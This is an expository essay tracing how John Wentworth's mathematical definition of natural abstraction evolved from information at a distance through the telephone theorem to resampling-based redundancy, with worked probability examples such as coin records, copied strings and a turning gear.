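# From information at a distance to redundancy: how the definition of natural abstraction changed

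## What is being defined, and the probability theory it needs

An abstraction is a description of a system that leaves out most of its detail and still answers a useful range of questions. For example, people describe the air in a room by its temperature and pressure, or a city by a street map. Since 2020 John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), has tried to work out mathematically which abstractions are *natural*. An abstraction is natural if the structure of the system itself singles it out and very different observers should end up with roughly the same one. David Lorell later joined him. The definition has changed several times.

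The standard example, from Wentworth's *Anatomy of a Gear*, is a gear turning in a gearbox. Each atom in a tiny patch of its metal has a velocity in three dimensions, so describing the motion of n atoms takes 3n numbers. An atom's jitter correlates with that of its neighbours, but the correlation dies away over a short distance, so someone who measured every atom in the patch would learn next to nothing about the jitter on the far side of the gear. The only information in the 3n numbers that is useful farther away is the gear's rotation speed. Averaging the motion of all the atoms, and allowing for the patch's distance from the axle, gives a decent estimate of that speed. Anyone who knows it can predict the average motion of every other patch, and of the gears that mesh with this one.

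Many everyday objects behave like this. Wentworth's example in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, is a water bottle. About six numbers fix where it is and which way it points, although it contains something like a mole of particles. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that the lid might be open, which would add a few more numbers. A short summary like this answers a very broad range of questions about an object, but not all of them. For example, predicting the sound it makes when struck requires knowing the vibrations of its parts.

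A definition of natural abstraction therefore has to include the rotation speed and exclude the alternatives. The full list of atomic velocities fails because it summarises nothing, and the velocity of one particular atom is short but useless anywhere else. Filan's example of a bad abstraction was an object made of random bits of Jupiter, Mars and a hat. Ideally the definition would separate good abstractions from bad ones without anyone first listing the questions that matter, since almost any summary looks good if you pick the questions to suit it.

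In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) motivate their definition by noting that two reasoners can agree on every prediction and still use quite different concepts. They want to know when one reasoner's concept is guaranteed to translate into the other's.

### Information in bits

The *entropy* of a variable, H(X), measures how uncertain an observer is about it before looking:

H(X) = −Σ P[x] log₂ P[x]

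Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits. *Conditional entropy*, H(Y|X), is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once X is known. It is zero exactly when X determines Y, that is, when Y is a function of X.

*Mutual information* is how much observing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). Wentworth's *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022) uses a toy system of a fair coin and a slip of paper on which someone writes how the coin landed. If the record is always correct, the coin and paper share 1 bit. If it is wrong 10% of the time, reading the paper leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coin, so they share 0.53 bits. Mutual information is the same in both directions, and it is zero exactly when the variables are independent.

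### Conditional independence and Markov chains

Two variables can share information merely because both depend on a third. For example, a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. You draw one without looking and flip it twice. Before the first flip, the second has a 50% chance of landing heads. If the first lands heads, you probably hold the coin that favours heads, and the chance of a second head rises to 82%. The two flips share 0.32 bits of information.

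Now suppose a label on the coin reveals which one it is. The first flip no longer helps at all in predicting the second. The flips are *conditionally independent* given the coin, which in symbols, with Λ for the coin's identity, is

P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ]

An equivalent way to write it is I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0: once you know Λ, the flips have no information left to share.

In a *Markov chain* A → M → B, A and B are independent given M, so whatever they have in common must pass through M. If a second clerk copies the first clerk's slip without seeing the coin, and also errs 10% of the time, the second slip matches the coin 82% of the time (two errors cancel). Its information about the coin is 0.32 bits, down from 0.53 for the first slip. By the tenth slip it is about 0.008 bits. No later clerk can raise this figure, whatever method they use, because each has only the previous slip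 to work from. In general, I(A;B) can never exceed I(A;M) along a chain A → M → B, a result called the *data processing inequality*.

Wentworth named *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) after the party game in which a whispered message passes down a line of people and comes out as nonsense. He cautions that a predictable change doesn't count as a loss of information. The air some way from a hot toaster is cooler than the toaster, but if the difference is predictable, anyone who knows it can correct for it and recover the toaster's temperature. Stray air currents do cause loss, because nobody can subtract their effects afterwards.

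### Graphs and Markov blankets

A *graphical model* is the usual tool for systems with a more complex structure than the line of clerks, such as a gear. It is a drawing with one node per variable and a link between variables that interact directly. For the gear, the nodes might be small patches of metal, and the links would join patches that touch.

When the links are arrows, the drawing is a *Bayes net*, and it is shorthand for an equation. The probability of the whole system is a product with one factor per variable, each factor being that variable's probability given the variables whose arrows point to it. For the bag of coins, with an arrow from the coin to each flip, the equation is

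P[Λ, X₁, X₂] = P[Λ] · P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ]

The graph constrains the distribution only through the missing arrow between the two flips. An arrow that is present permits a dependence but does not require one. Wentworth and Lorell state explicitly that if all the variables are independent of one another, they satisfy every graph over them.

A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that, once known, makes two parts of a system independent. Any middle link of a chain is a Markov blanket between the links on either side. *The Telephone Theorem* gives the physical example of a box that someone closes and later opens. The inside can affect the outside only through the walls or through the state of the box at the moments of closing and opening, so the walls and those two states form the blanket.

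We can divide the gear into a central patch and a series of wider and wider rings of metal around it. Each ring is a blanket between everything inside it and everything outside it, so the rings, in order, form a Markov chain. The data processing inequality therefore holds for the gear as it does for a line of clerks. Here "far away" means separated by many rings.

### Summaries and latents

A summary f(X) is a *sufficient statistic* for predicting Y if it does the job as well as X itself:

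P[Y | X] = P[Y | f(X)]

If you flip a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, the full record can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ forms, while the count of heads can take only 1,001 values. The count is exactly as good for predicting the next flip, because the order of the flips carries no information about the bias. Similarly, in the gear, the rotation speed estimated from one patch is, to a close approximation, a sufficient statistic for predicting distant patches.

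Sufficiency is always relative to a target. In *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, Alice covers a sheet of paper with random green and purple lines, makes a copy, erases the purple lines from the copy and sends it to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. If Carol wants to predict Bob's picture from Alice's, she can forget all of Alice's purple lines, but she would have to remember every line of both colors if she wanted to reproduce Alice's picture.

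A *latent* is a variable that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin or, for someone who can see only atoms, the rotation speed of a gear. The general set-up divides a system into *chunks* X₁, ..., Xₙ, usually small regions of space and time, and adds a latent Λ by specifying its joint distribution with the chunks.

Any rule for drawing a value of Λ given the chunks defines a latent, even "always 7" or "the complete state of every chunk". Sensible people can choose very different latents for the same data. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives the example of a set of numbers that Alice models as rolls of a single biased die and Bob models with a big, complicated neural net. Whenever they try to set up a bet, their odds are about the same. Yet Alice has a variable for the bias of the die, and Bob may have nothing that obviously corresponds to it.

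### Measuring error

Few of these conditions hold exactly in a real gear, so the theory needs a way to grade near misses. It uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which measures the penalty for using a distribution Q when the true one is P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P[x] log₂ (P[x] / Q[x])

The divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to record the data with a code designed for Q. It is 0.53 bits per flip when a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is treated as fair, and 0.74 when a fair coin is treated as landing heads 90% of the time. Because swapping the two distributions can change its value, the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, but it is zero only when they are the same.

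Wentworth and Lorell use this divergence to judge how well a graph fits. They compute the product that the graph represents and measure the divergence of the true distribution from that product. If the divergence is at most ε, the graph holds to within ε. In the bag-of-coins example, a modeller who ignores the coin's identity and treats the two flips as independent makes an error of 0.32 bits. This equals the mutual information between the flips, because mutual information is the divergence between the true joint distribution and the one that assumes independence. If the graph includes the coin's identity, the error is zero.

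The same device can express the claim that Y is a function of X. The graph has arrows from X to two copies of Y, written Y ← X → Y. Because the copies are identical, they can be independent given X only if X determines their value, and the graph's error equals H(Y|X). In the careless clerk example, the claim that the coin is a function of the paper has an error of 0.47 bits.

### The definitions in order

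- **2020, information at a distance.** Wentworth defines the abstraction of a chunk as the information in it that still helps to predict things far away.
- **2021, the telephone theorem.** Along an endless chain of Markov blankets, the only information that survives is what deterministic constraints carry, that is, equations between successive blankets that hold with probability 1 in the limit.
- **February 2022, resampling.** *Abstractions as Redundant Information* identifies abstract information with whatever survives when one repeatedly discards the value of a chunk and draws a new one from its distribution given all the others.
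- **December 2022, minimal latents.** The abstraction is now the latent that makes the chunks independent while containing no more information about them than any other latent that does so.
- **May 2023, the lightcone theorem.** Wentworth reworks the resampling argument for a finite number of steps, to get away from infinite limits.
- **Late 2023, natural latents.** The latent must make the chunks independent (mediation), and an observer must be able to learn it equally well after leaving out any one chunk (redundancy). By the account in *The Plan: 2025 Update*, this work took up most of 2023 and 2024.
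- **September 2025, the overhauled paper.** Wentworth and Lorell replace a paper from about a year earlier, which they call "mediocre" in the forum version of *Natural Latents*. Redundancy now means that each chunk alone determines the latent, exactly or nearly.

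## The first definition: information that stays relevant far away

In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020), Wentworth started from ordinary cases where people can ignore nearly all the detail and keep only the information that matters far away. Someone who types 4+3 at a Python prompt thinks about adding two numbers and can ignore the exact voltages in the processor, which affect things more than a few microns away only through the digits they encode. An astronomer who wants the path of the Sun can treat the other stars as points. A driver going from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan the Los Angeles end without knowing which streets they took out of San Francisco, as long as they know the highway and the rough time of arrival.

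### Nearby and far

The definition takes a collection of variables and gives each variable Xᵢ a set of others that count as nearby. Wentworth leaves the choice of that set open. It could be a region of space and time, or a Markov blanket in a graph. Every variable outside the set is far from Xᵢ, and we can write X_far for all of them together. A summary fᵢ(Xᵢ) is then good enough if

P[X_far | fᵢ(Xᵢ)] = P[X_far | Xᵢ]

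In other words, the summary is a sufficient statistic for predicting everything far away.

The full description of Xᵢ passes this test trivially, so the definition must also favor small summaries. The smallest summary that passes treats two values of Xᵢ as the same whenever they lead to the same forecast of the far variables. Suppose a slip of paper records two coin flips, and a distant clerk has a copy of the first result only. There are four possible slips but only two possible forecasts of the clerk's copy, so the minimal summary is the first flip. Wentworth warns that the summary with the least information doesn't always take the least computation to use.

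The equation averages over the nearby variables, so they don't appear in it. Some details matter only in certain circumstances, as when a program returns one of two variables depending on a third. A stricter definition would keep everything that could matter in any circumstance, but Wentworth chose to average because someone who cares about the number on the screen is happy to average over the likely voltages of neighbouring wires.

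Averaging can lose information, though. Let X and Z be two fair coins lying next to each other, and let a distant light be on exactly when they differ. Both coins together determine the state of the light, but neither coin alone gives any information about it. The definition therefore allows us to discard X when summarising X, and to discard Z when summarising Z, which leaves us unable to predict the light. If we instead treat the pair as a single variable, the summary is whether the coins match, which is enough to predict the light.

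Wentworth expected this kind of information to be rare at long range. Uncertainty about any one variable can destroy information that depends on the relation among many, and a large noisy system has many unknown variables. He proposed a measure of such information and proved that leaving hidden variables out of the model can only reduce it, but he didn't show by how much. As a quick test, he built a system of 1,000 normally distributed variables with random links and looked at 100 of them. A single shared component accounted for about 98.9% of the correlation. When he varied the strength of the links, the variables switched abruptly from nearly independent to almost perfectly correlated.

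That test could not have found the worst case. In a jointly normal system, a variable that is uncorrelated with each of X and Z is also independent of the pair, so a case like the two coins and the light cannot occur.

### Many chunks at once

Wentworth's *Public Static*, from June 2020, gives a more careful version. It starts with a list of queries and defines the high-level model as whatever the low-level model implies about the answers. He points out that this lets anyone cheat by choosing queries that their favourite map happens to answer. Restricting the queries to distant variables removes most of that freedom. It also suggests why small summaries should exist, since the many noisy variables between a chunk and anything far from it wipe out the fine detail.

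One reader wondered whether "noisy" was the right word. A brick wall six feet away hides whatever is behind it, but most people would call the wall opaque rather than noisy. The reader noticed that the equation is the same either way. It depends only on whether the detail is still useful at a distance, not on why it was lost.

*Public Static* also applies the definition to many chunks in parallel. Pick any set of chunks X₁, ..., Xₖ such that no two are close together, and write Fᵢ for the summary fᵢ(Xᵢ). Then

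P[X₁, ..., Xₖ, F₁, ..., Fₖ] = P[F₁, ..., Fₖ] · P[X₁ | F₁] · ... · P[Xₖ | Fₖ]

Chunks that are far apart are independent once you know their summaries. On a computer chip, for example, the exact voltages in two distant circuits should be roughly independent given the binary values they represent. Wentworth found this version the most useful starting point for his own work.

The summaries usually depend on one another. Each patch of the gear gives an estimate of the rotation speed, and these estimates nearly agree. But every variable in the definition is a function of some chunk, so there is no separate variable for the rotation speed of the gear.

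Another reader noticed that the few numbers that summarize a gas preserve none of its spatial layout, while a street map preserves much of a city's. Working chunk by chunk also helps with this difference. Wentworth replied that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow lie in between, since they use basically the same abstraction as the ideal gas but apply it separately in each small cell of space.

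### Interventions

Prediction and control require different summaries. A barometer reading helps to predict tomorrow's storm, so a summary used for prediction has to include it. A summary used for control can leave it out, because moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather.

Wentworth therefore gave a causal variant of the definition. In the notation of causal modelling, do(X = x) means that someone sets X to x from outside. Let f\* be a value of the summary, and let x\* be any detailed state of Xᵢ with fᵢ(x\*) = f\*. The requirement is that

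P[X_far | do(fᵢ(Xᵢ) = f\*), do(X_s = x_s)] = P[X_far | do(Xᵢ = x\*), do(X_s = x_s)]

for every such x\* and every set X_s of far variables that one might also want to control. Setting the summary means picking any detailed state that fits it, and the equation requires all of those states to have the same effect far away. The driver's version is "get to the highway by noon and work out the details later", which is a sound plan only if the details really don't matter. The second intervention, on X_s, is there because the driver may also want to compare different routes within Los Angeles, and the summary has to remain adequate for all of them. Wentworth's most demanding version covers both cases, so that the same summary works whether one observes Xᵢ or sets it.

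This is too strict for much of physics. Someone could, in principle, push all the molecules in a cell of fluid into one corner. The number of molecules would stay the same, but the fluid would not behave as fluid dynamics predicts. *Public Static* offers a weaker requirement, in which setting the summary means drawing a detailed state at random from those that fit it. Molecules almost never end up in one corner by chance, so the abstraction still holds.

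The weaker requirement covers only typical details, and sometimes a person has a reason to choose atypical ones. A reader of *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* gave the example of row hammer, an attack in which a program accesses certain rows of computer memory so often that electric charge leaks and flips bits in neighboring rows. One can ignore the charges when running ordinary programs, but the attacker's program is so unusual that an average over ordinary programs barely reflects it.

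### The linear network

Finding these summaries means working out which values of one set of variables give the same distribution over another set. In a general network, this belongs to a class of counting problems thought to be harder than NP-complete problems. Wentworth began with networks in which each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus normally distributed noise. Standard matrix methods are enough to find the summaries in these networks.

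The experiment used 50,000 such variables, connected in a random mesh on a flat surface so that most pairs were many steps apart. He picked neighbourhoods of roughly 110 variables each and computed the covariances between every variable in one and every variable in another. A *singular value decomposition* splits a table of covariances into channels. Each channel pairs a weighted sum of variables on one side with a weighted sum on the other, and its singular value is the covariance between them. A channel with a singular value of zero carries no information, so the number of nonzero values is the number of quantities that a complete summary must contain.

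For the first pair of neighbourhoods, the values began at about 599,000, then fell to 122, 0.19, 0.001 and 0.0002. Wentworth attributed the smallest ones to rounding error and concluded that a summary needed at most seven numbers, and more likely three. For a different distant neighbourhood, it needed at most eight, and again probably three. The two most important quantities in the first neighbourhood were nearly the same in both comparisons, with correlations of about 0.996. The natural abstraction idea predicts this, since the summary of a region shouldn't depend on which distant region it is compared with.

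The boundary of a neighbourhood is always a Markov blanket, so Wentworth checked whether the method had merely found the boundary. When he enlarged the neighbourhood, the number of boundary variables grew but the size of the summary stayed flat.

Wentworth presented the idea in May 2021 at a summit on applied category theory and AI safety. According to Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021), he was going to argue that alien minds with similar data would probably use most of the abstractions that humans use every day. His slides, Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, list billiards and electronics as physical examples, but the singular values they show come from the linear network, so they are not evidence about colliding billiard balls.

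Even for linear networks, the evidence has limits. Wentworth tuned the weights to a critical point between two uninteresting regimes: with weaker links, noise erased everything at a distance, and with stronger links, one giant component dominated. He reasoned that a system that abstracts well at the critical point should also do so on either side of it. In random graphs without a spatial layout, where no two variables are far apart, the summaries grew to 10 or 12 numbers and matched each other only some of the time. Covariances also depend on the variables' units, so a small singular value can belong to a channel that carries a lot of information about something that varies little. Deciding which values to treat as zero therefore takes judgement.

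Wentworth had hoped to extend the method to more complicated systems by treating each small region as approximately linear, but this didn't work for chaotic systems. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until detailed long-range prediction is impossible. He regarded this as a central cause of abstraction, because only the information that survives chaos remains predictable. But a chaotic trajectory moves away and later returns close to its starting point, and a linear approximation near that point doesn't capture the long loop in between. Local approximations therefore can't show which information the loop will destroy. Wentworth ran into this problem sooner than he had expected, abandoned the approach and went back to theory.

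### The telephone theorem

The 2020 condition is also awkward because it is all or nothing. Taken literally, it keeps any information that has even a slight effect far away. In the line of clerks who each make errors 10% of the time, the tenth slip reads heads 55% of the time if the coin landed heads and 45% of the time if it landed tails. The slip therefore contains very little information about the coin, but more than zero, so an exact summary of the coin for predicting the slip has to keep the result of the flip. The same is true for the thousandth slip.

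*The Telephone Theorem* deals with this by letting the distance go to infinity. Wentworth had earlier worked out that information passes from one variable to another without loss only if a deterministic constraint carries it. He dropped the result as a dead end because he wanted to describe systems full of randomness. Two and a half months later, while looking at a drawing of nested Markov blankets, he realised that the amount of information must eventually stop falling, and that his earlier result applies when it does.

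Let M₀ be the source and M₁, M₂, ... the successive blankets around it, forming a Markov chain M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → .... In the limit of large n, everything that Mₙ reveals about M₀ is in some function fₙ(Mₙ), and these functions satisfy

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁)

with probability 1 in the limit. The argument goes as follows.

1. No blanket has more information about the source than the one before it, so I(M₀;Mₙ₊₁) ≤ I(M₀;Mₙ). This is the data processing inequality.
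2. Mutual information can't be negative. A quantity that never rises and has a floor must approach some limit, provided it was finite to begin with.
3. The loss at each step therefore shrinks towards zero. In a Markov chain this loss equals I(M₀;Mₙ|Mₙ₊₁), the amount that Mₙ would add for someone who already has Mₙ₊₁.
4. Suppose that the loss is exactly zero. Then Mₙ adds nothing to Mₙ₊₁, and because this is a Markov chain, Mₙ₊₁ never added anything to Mₙ. For all values that can occur together, P[M₀|Mₙ] = P[M₀|Mₙ₊₁].
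5. Define fₙ(Mₙ) as this whole forecast, that is, the list of probabilities for every possible value of M₀ given Mₙ. The two forecasts are equal, so fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁), which is the deterministic constraint. And the forecast contains everything Mₙ has to offer about M₀, since anyone who has the forecast can make the same prediction without looking at Mₙ.

The converse also holds. If two blankets satisfy a constraint of this form, and each gives information about the source only through that constraint, then both give the same forecast of the source, and no information about the source is lost between them.

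The proof in *The Telephone Theorem* covers only a loss of exactly zero. As a commenter pointed out, the loss in a real chain may keep shrinking without ever reaching zero. Pinsker's inequality can close this gap because it guarantees that a small loss of information makes only a small difference to forecasts. If a step loses 0.01 bits, the probabilities that the two blankets give for any event at the source differ on average by at most about 6 percentage points. Most steps in a long chain must lose less than that, because if the source holds 1 bit, at most 100 steps can lose 0.01 bits or more.

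### Worked chains

The clerks show what happens when no constraint exists. After n copies, the chance that the slip is wrong is (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2.

| Copies | Chance that the slip is wrong | Information about the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 2 | 18% | 0.32 bits |
| 5 | 34% | 0.08 bits |
| 10 | 45% | 0.008 bits |
| 20 | 49% | 0.0001 bits |

Far down the line, each new copy has about 64% as much information about the coin as the one before. The forecasts of neighbouring clerks become more alike, as the theorem requires, but only because they all approach 50%. The tenth clerk can be 55% sure of the coin, and the eleventh 54%.

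Suppose each slip also records a second coin, which every clerk copies perfectly. Information about the pair starts at 2 bits and falls to 1.53 after one copy, 1.32 after two and 1.08 after five, approaching the 1 bit carried by the second coin, which is the deterministic constraint. In the long run, information is either kept almost perfectly or lost altogether, though a single step can lose part of it.

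Wentworth's physical example is a sealed box of gas. The blankets are snapshots of all its molecules at successive times. Collisions amplify quantum uncertainty until the earlier positions and velocities are useless for prediction. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same from one snapshot to the next, so they are what a long-range forecast can use. Physicists already describe a gas with these variables, or with the equivalent set of temperature, density and pressure. If someone found another conserved quantity, forecasts could use that too.

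Information sometimes seems to travel a long way in a single hop, as when a person sees a star. When a reader raised this point, Wentworth replied that the light still crosses many layers of mostly empty space and could scatter or fade in any of them. It feels like one hop because each layer passes on almost all the information.

### The string that gets copied twice

A constraint can be absent at every finite step and still exist in the limit. Wentworth calls this the big loophole. In his example, someone cuts two new pieces of string to match the length of an original, then throws the original away. Each new piece has an independent random error with a standard deviation of σ. The person then repeats the process with each new piece, and so on. After n rounds there are 2ⁿ strings, and none is exactly as long as the one it was copied from.

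In a single line of strings, with one copy made each round, the error would grow to σ√n after n rounds. This grows without limit, so eventually the string would carry no information about the original.

With two copies each time, the average does much better. Round n adds 2ⁿ new independent errors, and averaging them leaves a variance of only σ²/2ⁿ. The total variance of the average, as a measurement of the original length, is

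σ²/2 + σ²/4 + ... + σ²/2ⁿ = σ²(1 − 1/2ⁿ)

The error is 0.71σ after one round, 0.87σ after two and 0.98σ after five, and it never goes above σ. So even after a million rounds, the whole collection is as good as a single direct measurement of the original string.

Suppose the original length varies with a standard deviation of 10σ. After 100 rounds of single copying, 0.5 bits of information about it remain, while double copying preserves 3.3 bits no matter how many rounds there are.

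The average length is the constraint. The probability that any two rounds have exactly the same average is zero, but the gap between successive averages shrinks to about 0.03σ by round ten and 0.001σ by round twenty. The phrase "with probability 1 in the limit" therefore means that the two sides get arbitrarily close, not that exact equality becomes more likely.

The length survives because it is copied, but copying alone doesn't always suffice. In the clerk example, if two clerks copy every slip, the number of slips doubles each round while the information in each falls to about 64%. Since 2 × 0.64 is greater than 1, the whole collection of slips always retains some information about the coin. If the clerks make errors 20% of the time, each slip keeps only about 36%. Since 2 × 0.36 is less than 1, the information dies out even though the number of slips keeps doubling. Probability theorists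 have worked out the threshold, which for two copies per slip is an error rate of about 14.6%. Strings have no such threshold because an extra centimetre in the original remains, on average, an extra centimetre in every later copy.

Wentworth asked whether constraints that appear only in the limit always come from averaging many independent errors. He suspected so, but had no proof.

### How much the theorem establishes

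A commenter on *The Telephone Theorem* gave what they called an uncharitable summary of it: to predict M₀ from Mₙ, it is enough to keep the forecast of M₀ given Mₙ, and in the long run these forecasts stop changing. The commenter found the first claim tautological and took the second to mean only that you can't keep losing information forever.

This is a fair description of the proof, because the function fₙ that it constructs is the forecast itself and so is automatically sufficient for forecasting. Wentworth's case for the theorem rests more on its uses. Looking for equations that hold between neighbouring layers is a local problem, and generally easier than computing probabilities across a huge network. But the proof doesn't supply such equations in a convenient form, because calculating the forecast takes the same computation that he wanted to avoid. A quantity like energy has to be found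 by other means. Checking that it is conserved is then fairly easy, but it is much harder to know that no other quantities are conserved.

The theorem also doesn't imply that the summary is small. If the clerks copied an entire encyclopedia without error, the constraint would be the whole encyclopedia. The gas is a less artificial example. Under classical mechanics, with no quantum uncertainty and no outside disturbance, the exact state of every molecule now determines the exact state at any earlier time, so no information is lost and fₙ is the complete list of positions and velocities. The list shrinks to energy, number and volume only because something injects noise and the dynamics amplify it. This is a fact about gases, and it doesn't follow from the theorem. For a while, Wentworth relied on intuitions from physics and treated deterministic constraints as more or less implying a small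 number of dimensions, but he later came to think that this was arguably false in general.

The wording of the original post made matters worse. It presents the theorems as showing that the abstractions people use are estimates of deterministic constraints in the world around them. One reviewer, who had pressed Wentworth at length for the details, took this to mean that he could trace the English statement back to the mathematics, and could not find the connection. The reviewer liked the underlying intuition and thought the results merely suggestive. It is hard to disagree about this sentence. That people's everyday concepts summarise information relevant at a distance is a belief Wentworth states separately, and the theorem starts from there. (The same reviewer also complained that the theorem is informative only for infinite chains, an objection which shaped much of the later work.)

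The theorem also differs from the 2020 definition in what it summarises, as the commenter noticed. The definition summarises one chunk to predict everything far from it, whereas the theorem summarises more and more distant blankets to predict one fixed variable, M₀. The number of bits is the same in both directions, but the summaries differ. The clerks' forecast of the unreliably copied coin approaches 50% with distance. In the other direction, an exact summary of the source has to include that coin at every finite distance, for the reason given earlier. There are also many objects far from a gear to predict, and the theorem does not guarantee that they all require the same summary of a given patch. The best evidence on that point is still the correlation of 0.996 in the linear network.

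Another reader worried about everyday cases in which information seems to vanish from some layers and come back in later ones, which the data processing inequality forbids. For example, people who mishear something can ask the speaker to repeat it a week or a month later. Someone may also have an insight, lose it, recover it and write it down in a book.

The message was somewhere else in the layer all along. A properly drawn blanket includes every route by which the past can affect the future, so it never loses the message. If the speaker can repeat the message, the speaker's memory is part of the blanket, and so is any notebook that records it. A blanket may therefore have to contain a lot. For clerks in a line it is one slip of paper, but for a conversation between two people it is everything that either of them remembers, and a constraint across that blanket may involve bits of information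 scattered over many places.

The theorem applies to any nested sequence of blankets, which Wentworth presents as a strength, but different sequences can give different answers for the same object. If the box of gas is perfectly insulated, snapshots at successive times preserve its energy indefinitely, but layers of air further and further from the box carry no trace of it. So the energy counts as an abstraction of the gas along the first sequence but not the second, and the theorem has no rule for combining the two. Each choice of source and sequence has its own fₙ. *The Telephone Theorem* does suggest that natural abstractions all fit into one global collection, but it relies on a separate result for this. Five months later, *Abstractions as Redundant Information* said that one advantage of starting from redundancy instead was that it doesn't need separate summaries for separate pairs of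 variables.

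## The second definition: information that survives resampling

Most pencils have a graphite core inside a wooden shaft. Someone can learn this from almost any pencil and use it to predict what is inside almost any other. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth described a good abstraction as one that people can learn in many places and use in many others. Similarly, one can learn a gear's rotation speed from any patch of its metal and use it to predict how any other patch moves.

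Applying this idea requires only a list of chunks and their joint distribution, without first picking a source and a sequence of Markov blankets. Wentworth noticed that the telephone theorem, by which only deterministic constraints carry information indefinitely, works only for information that many layers hold at once. He then found a procedure that picks out such information, and arrived at the intuition about pencils last.

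### Discarding and redrawing

Suppose you have the genomes of many people and throw one away. Whatever you can still work out about it from the others is redundant. At most positions the others all agree, so the lost genome almost certainly agreed with them. At a few positions they differ, and if 10% of them have a certain mutation, the lost genome had it with a probability of about 10%.

Wentworth turns this into a procedure by filling the gap with a new genome, drawn according to these probabilities, and then doing the same thing again and again. In general:

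1. Draw a value for every chunk from the joint distribution P. Call this starting state X(0).
2. Pick one chunk at random and discard its value.
3. Draw a new value for it from its distribution given the current values of all the other chunks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and see what the final state still reveals about X(0).

If X₋ᵢ stands for all the chunks except Xᵢ, step 3 is

P[Xᵢ(t+1) | X(t)] = P[Xᵢ | X₋ᵢ = X₋ᵢ(t)]

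Because the start comes from P and every redraw uses P's own conditional probabilities, each later state also has the distribution P. The state after a million redraws is as typical of the system as the first one. The only thing that changes is how much the two have in common. Wentworth defines the redundant information in the system as what they share in the long run:

redundant information = I(X(0); X(∞))

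The abstraction itself is then any summary F of the start that is sufficient for predicting the long-run state:

P[X(∞) | X(0)] = P[X(∞) | F(X(0))]

As in the telephone theorem, one can always take F to be the whole forecast.

For the gear, the chunks are patches of about a hundred atoms each. When you discard one patch, the others still give a precise estimate of the rotation speed, so the new atoms get velocities that average out to the same rotation, with new individual jitter. After you redraw every patch many times, none of the original jitter is left, but the gear is still turning at nearly the same speed.

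Statisticians call this procedure *Gibbs sampling*. It belongs to a family of methods called Markov chain Monte Carlo, which they use to draw typical samples from complicated distributions. They count it as a failure if the final state still depends on the starting state, whereas Wentworth wants to know what information about the starting state remains.

One reader was puzzled about which distribution the genomes come from. If we already know how common every mutation is, we learn nothing about one person's genome from an unrelated person's, and redrawing a genome just means picking a new person. The genomes share information only because we start out uncertain about the frequencies. Similarly, the two flips from the bag of coins become independent once we know from a label which coin was drawn.

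Another commenter thought this threatened the whole project, because the universe may contain no real randomness. The probabilities would then belong to some observer, and the abstractions might depend on that observer too. Wentworth had told a different reader that all his definitions are made within a "God's eye" model of the system, and that he expected an agent inside the system to be able to usefully measure only the system's natural abstractions. But the definition of redundant information doesn't establish that agents are limited in this way.

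### A coin and its record

The smallest example is the coin and its written record. Suppose the record is always right and the coin shows heads, so the slip reads "H". If you discard the coin's value and redraw it given the slip, you get heads. If you then discard the slip and redraw it given the coin, you get "H". The result survives any number of redraws, so the pair has 1 bit of redundant information.

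Now suppose the record is wrong 10% of the time. Each redraw copies one chunk from the other with a 10% chance of error, so as the redraws alternate, the information is eventually lost, just as it was in the line of careless clerks. As before, information lasts indefinitely only if it satisfies a deterministic constraint, here f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

By this standard, almost nothing in the real world is redundant. In any finite system where every combination of values is possible, standard theory implies that the long-run state is independent of the initial state, so I(X(0); X(∞)) is exactly zero.

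In practice, the time it takes to lose all trace of the start grows with the number of variables, often exponentially. Suppose ten clerks look at the coin, each writes down the result with a 10% chance of error, and someone then takes the coin away. The chunks are now the ten slips. If most of the other nine read heads, the coin almost certainly landed heads, so the slip you redraw will read heads with a probability of nearly 90%. The original result can be lost only when chance errors produce a five–five tie, because the majority can then go either way. Reaching a tie takes a little over 1,000 redraws on average with ten slips, about 250,000 with twenty, and about 3 × 10²³ with a hundred.

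The error rate is 10% in every case. With one coin and one slip, the coin's result is lost within a few dozen redraws. With a hundred slips, it survives more redraws than any computer could run. Taken literally, however, the definition gives zero surviving information in both cases. Wentworth therefore applies it to infinitely large systems, where the final state can still depend on the initial one.

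### A stick measured many times

Wentworth uses a stick of length L and N independent measurements of it to illustrate a difficulty specific to infinite systems. Each measurement has random error with standard deviation σ. To keep the calculation simple, he redraws the values in a fixed order. In each round, he redraws the length given all the measurements, then redraws all the measurements given the new length.

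The average of N measurements is off by about σ/√N. So when you redraw the length, it lands about σ/√N away from the current average. When you redraw the measurements, their new average lands about σ/√N away from the new length. The two shifts are independent, so their squares add, and one round moves the estimate by about σ√(2/N). Over many rounds the estimate takes a random walk, in which distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. After T rounds it has drifted by about

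σ√(2T/N)

With 10,000 measurements and σ = 1 mm, a single round moves the estimate by 0.014 mm. To express the loss in bits, we also need to know how much sticks vary. The last column of the table assumes a standard deviation of 10 mm.

| Rounds | Typical drift | Information left about the original length |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 mm | 6.1 bits |
| 5,000 | 1.0 mm | 3.3 bits |
| 100,000 | 4.5 mm | 1.2 bits |
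| 1,000,000 | 14 mm | 0.1 bits |

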